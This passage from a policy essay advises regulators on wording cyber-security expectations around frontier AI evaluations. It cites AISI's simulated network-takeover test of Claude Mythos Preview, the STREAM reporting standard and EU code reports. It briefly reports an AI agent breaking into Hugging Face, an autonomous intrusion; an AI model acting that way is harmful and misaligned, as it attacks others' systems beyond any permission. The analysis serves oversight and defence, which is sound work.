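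Telling firms to assume a scenario, as Hong Kong did with attacks at "machine scale and speed", requires less testing. The regulator describes the attack and firms rehearse it, whichever model might be behind it. The description can be precise. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines one kind of attacker that AI developers should protect their models against. It is roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and start with no access to the target. AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside, so a regulator who combined the two would have to choose one starting point. A scenario can remain usable for years, but it may demand more of firms than the evidence supports.

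Finally, a regulator can set an outcome that does not depend on any test condition, such as restoring card payments within 12 hours. The OCC gains the same advantage when it grades banks' own AI by consequence. But a bank can meet a recovery target by rehearsing an easy attack, and fast recovery does not help customers whose data an attacker has already copied.

| Wording | Test conditions it depends on | Rough useful life | Main weakness |
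|---|---|---|---|
| Name a model | Checkpoint, safeguards, scaffold, token budget | Weeks to months | Misses other models that are just as capable |
| Name a capability level | Tasks, token budget, number of attempts, defenders | Months, until most leading models reach it | Someone has to test every new model |
| Assume a scenario | The attacker's starting access, defenders | A few years | May go beyond the evidence |
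| Set an outcome | None for the limit itself | Many years | Firms can choose an easy rehearsal |

The useful lives are judgements based on how quickly results changed in 2026. They are a reason to put the outcome and the scenario in the main text, and the test results and model names in an annex that the regulator can replace without changing what firms must do.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank supervisor had wanted to act on the AI Security Institute's April result by 1 May 2026. A weak draft might read:

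> *Weak version (illustration only)*
>
> Frontier AI models can now take over an entire corporate network without human help. Firms should ensure without delay that their defences can withstand such attacks.

A bank's board would not learn from this that Mythos Preview failed in seven of its ten attempts, or that nobody was defending the network. A bank with good monitoring could not tell whether the result applied to it. An examiner would also struggle to enforce the demand, because no bank can prove that its defences would withstand every such attack.

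A better draft would be longer:

> *Illustration only, better version dated 1 May 2026*
>
> This expectation assumes an attacker who already controls one staff computer, uses an AI model to carry out the rest of the attack without expert help, and has the resources for several attempts. It covers internal networks connected to the firm's important business services, but not suppliers' networks or building controls. By 30 September 2026, firms should rehearse this attack with their normal monitoring switched on. They should report to their board when they detected it, whether they contained it before it reached an important service, and whether they could restore that service within their existing impact tolerance. If they could not, they should agree a dated plan to fix the problem. The expectation is based on AISI's report of 13 April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated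 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI gave the model access to the network and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for triggering alerts. The model was still improving when it reached the token limit. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network. The supervisor will review this expectation by 30 April 2027. It will do so within 30 days if a government institute publishes results from a defended network, if a model that anyone can download completes the same simulation, or if an AI model breaks into a monitored organisation without a person directing the break-in. The supervisor may then tighten or relax the expectation.

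AISI tested an attack without defenders, so this draft has each bank test what difference its own defenders would make. The bank doesn't need access to Mythos Preview, because human testers can follow a similar series of steps. The draft sets no detection time in minutes, since AISI did not report how long the attacks took.

A higher success count is not one of the review triggers, because chance alone could easily produce one. If AISI tested five more models, each with a true success rate of 30%, there would be about a 56% chance that at least one succeeded five or more times in ten, and the supervisor would then be reviewing its demand because of a lucky run.

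By mid-August, two events would have triggered a review. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the simulation. The later Mythos checkpoint did better in May, but that would only have required a new line in the evidence paragraph.

A review in August might have left the rehearsal unchanged but widened the range of attackers banks should consider, since Kimi K3's users don't need a developer's permission. It could also have led to a second rehearsal for small firms, whose networks may look more like AISI's.

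The main argument against the longer draft is that it gives firms an excuse. A bank could quote the evidence paragraph and say the result doesn't apply because its own network has defenders. But the supervisor could then ask for the rehearsal results, which would show whether those defenders noticed anything. With the weak draft, the bank could simply assert that its defences were adequate.

### Standards for reporting evaluations

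The evidence paragraph was easy to write because AISI had published most of the conditions. But in its April post, AISI did not identify the checkpoint, describe the scaffold or say whether safeguards were on. A standard checklist could have prompted AISI to include all three.

The closest thing to an expectation that keeps the caveats is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). They developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society to help governments avoid both too much and too little caution. Under STREAM, a developer reports the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results. The developer also states which findings would show that its conclusions are wrong. A regulator could use those findings as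 triggers for a review.

Any sector regulator can use STREAM, since it is public and comes with a three-page template. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three developers' reports from spring 2025, and a regulator's staff could do the same with a new system card. But the first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cyber security would be relatively straightforward. The summary checklist has no item for whether a target had defenders, so a cyber version would need to add one. STREAM assesses how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can still get a good grade.

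Government guidance is less complete. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide from CAISI in January 2026, with a section on analysing and reporting results. The guide is voluntary, and CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff but expected readers of evaluation reports to benefit too. It was apparently still a draft in July, since the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) linked to the draft version.

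That network has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. In its public guidance, it encourages testers to define exactly what they are measuring and acknowledge what they left out. But the network excluded two subjects that matter a great deal to a bank supervisor. One is agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, as on AISI's ranges. The other is how to interpret the results.

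NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. A bank could use it to test a customer-service agent, and its supervisor could ask to see the results. The framework would be much less useful for judging what an attacker's model can do.

### Model reports under the EU code

The EU's AI Office already has access to much of the information that sector regulators lack. Developers can choose to follow a code of practice to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires its signatories to give the AI Office a "Model Report" on each of their most advanced models.

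The developer has to explain how it ran and scored its evaluations, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how scores differ between model versions and test settings. It must provide at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also has to justify why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

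The code also covers results that go out of date. A developer must update its report if the model's capabilities change materially, for instance through new tools or more computing power. New evidence that a test was a poor guide to the real world can also require an update. For its most capable models, the developer sends an updated report at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. A bank regulator could copy this combination of specific triggers and a regular deadline.

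The AI Office normally receives the full report by the time the model goes on the market, with redactions only if national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, from which the developer can remove commercially sensitive information and details whose publication would weaken its safeguards. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential. A bank supervisor or a health regulator therefore has no routine access to the full report.

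Article 75 of the Act provides a narrow exception. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office for help. In finance, that authority may be the bank's supervisor, for example when the system is a credit-scoring tool. The article does not help a supervisor who wants to know what attackers could do with the same model.

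Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Lena argues that this access is not enough, because developers do not have to disclose choices that affect how safe a model appears, such as when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices. Sector regulators could use it without asking the AI Office for anything.

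### New tests in the EU and the US

The European Commission expects the EU evaluation capacity to be operational in 2027. The capacity is meant to check developers' safeguards as well as their models' abilities, and to give early warning of risks. The Commission describes its users as the AI Office and the developers. It does not mention sector regulators, who would depend on what the capacity publishes or the AI Office passes on.

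Sector regulators have a better chance of seeing results from a separate testing platform, which ENISA and the European Commission's research centre plan to develop by the end of 2026. Sectoral authorities will help organise it. The Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* lists finance, health and energy among the sectors that could use it. Organisations will test defensive AI tools, including on simulated critical infrastructure, and ENISA will combine the results.

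The platform's results could help a regulator judge whether AI-enabled defences are good enough to recommend, but they may be hard to compare because participants will choose their own tools and methods. The platform is not for assessing the risks of general-purpose models.

Many financial authorities sit on the ESRB's board, so they could easily use its quarterly reassessment of frontier AI to check whether any of their review triggers had been met. The board has committed to considering whether new developments should change supervisory expectations and testing frameworks, but has not published what evidence would lead to a change. Regulators of hospitals or power companies are not on the board and would have to rely on what it publishes.

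*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress that would each have a new regulator in the Commerce Department establish a system of evaluations for advanced AI. None was law in early December. For a bank examiner or a state insurance commissioner, the important detail would be whether the new regulator could share the results and test conditions with them.

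### Secrecy, staff and stable rules

Regulators can't publish everything they know about a model, because some details, such as those of an unpatched flaw, would help attackers. But most test conditions are harmless to publish, since an attacker learns nothing useful from knowing that a test capped tokens or had no defenders.

If a condition is sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer share it with an independent third party, such as an AI institute, and include a statement from that party in its report. Evaluators with inside access, such as METR at Anthropic, could write similar statements. A supervisor could then cite the statement as evidence, though banks would have to trust it.

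A shortage of technical staff may be harder to solve. When the Commission published the code in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They worried that nobody there had the job of following frontier developments. They pointed to the UK's AISI as a better model because it actively recruits technical staff and pays them much more than government usually does. A hospital or water regulator, for which AI is one of many concerns, probably cannot compete for the same people.

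For each major evaluation, one institute could write a paragraph that includes the test conditions, like the one in the better draft, and every regulator could copy it. The EU's financial authorities already copy demands from one another, so this would not be a new practice for them. Regulators would also copy any errors, so the institute would need to date the paragraph and tell them when it changed.

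Firms also need demands to stay the same long enough to act on them. A bank that has hired staff and booked testers for a September rehearsal should not have to start again because a new model comes out in August. The experts behind the code faced a similar problem and suggested reviewing it regularly, such as every two years, with immediate changes only in very rare cases.

A financial supervisor would probably need to review its expectations more often than that. It could update the evidence paragraph as soon as AISI published a new result, but give firms several months' notice before changing what they have to rehearse. An urgent threat, such as attackers using a flaw in software that most banks run, would justify a separate alert.
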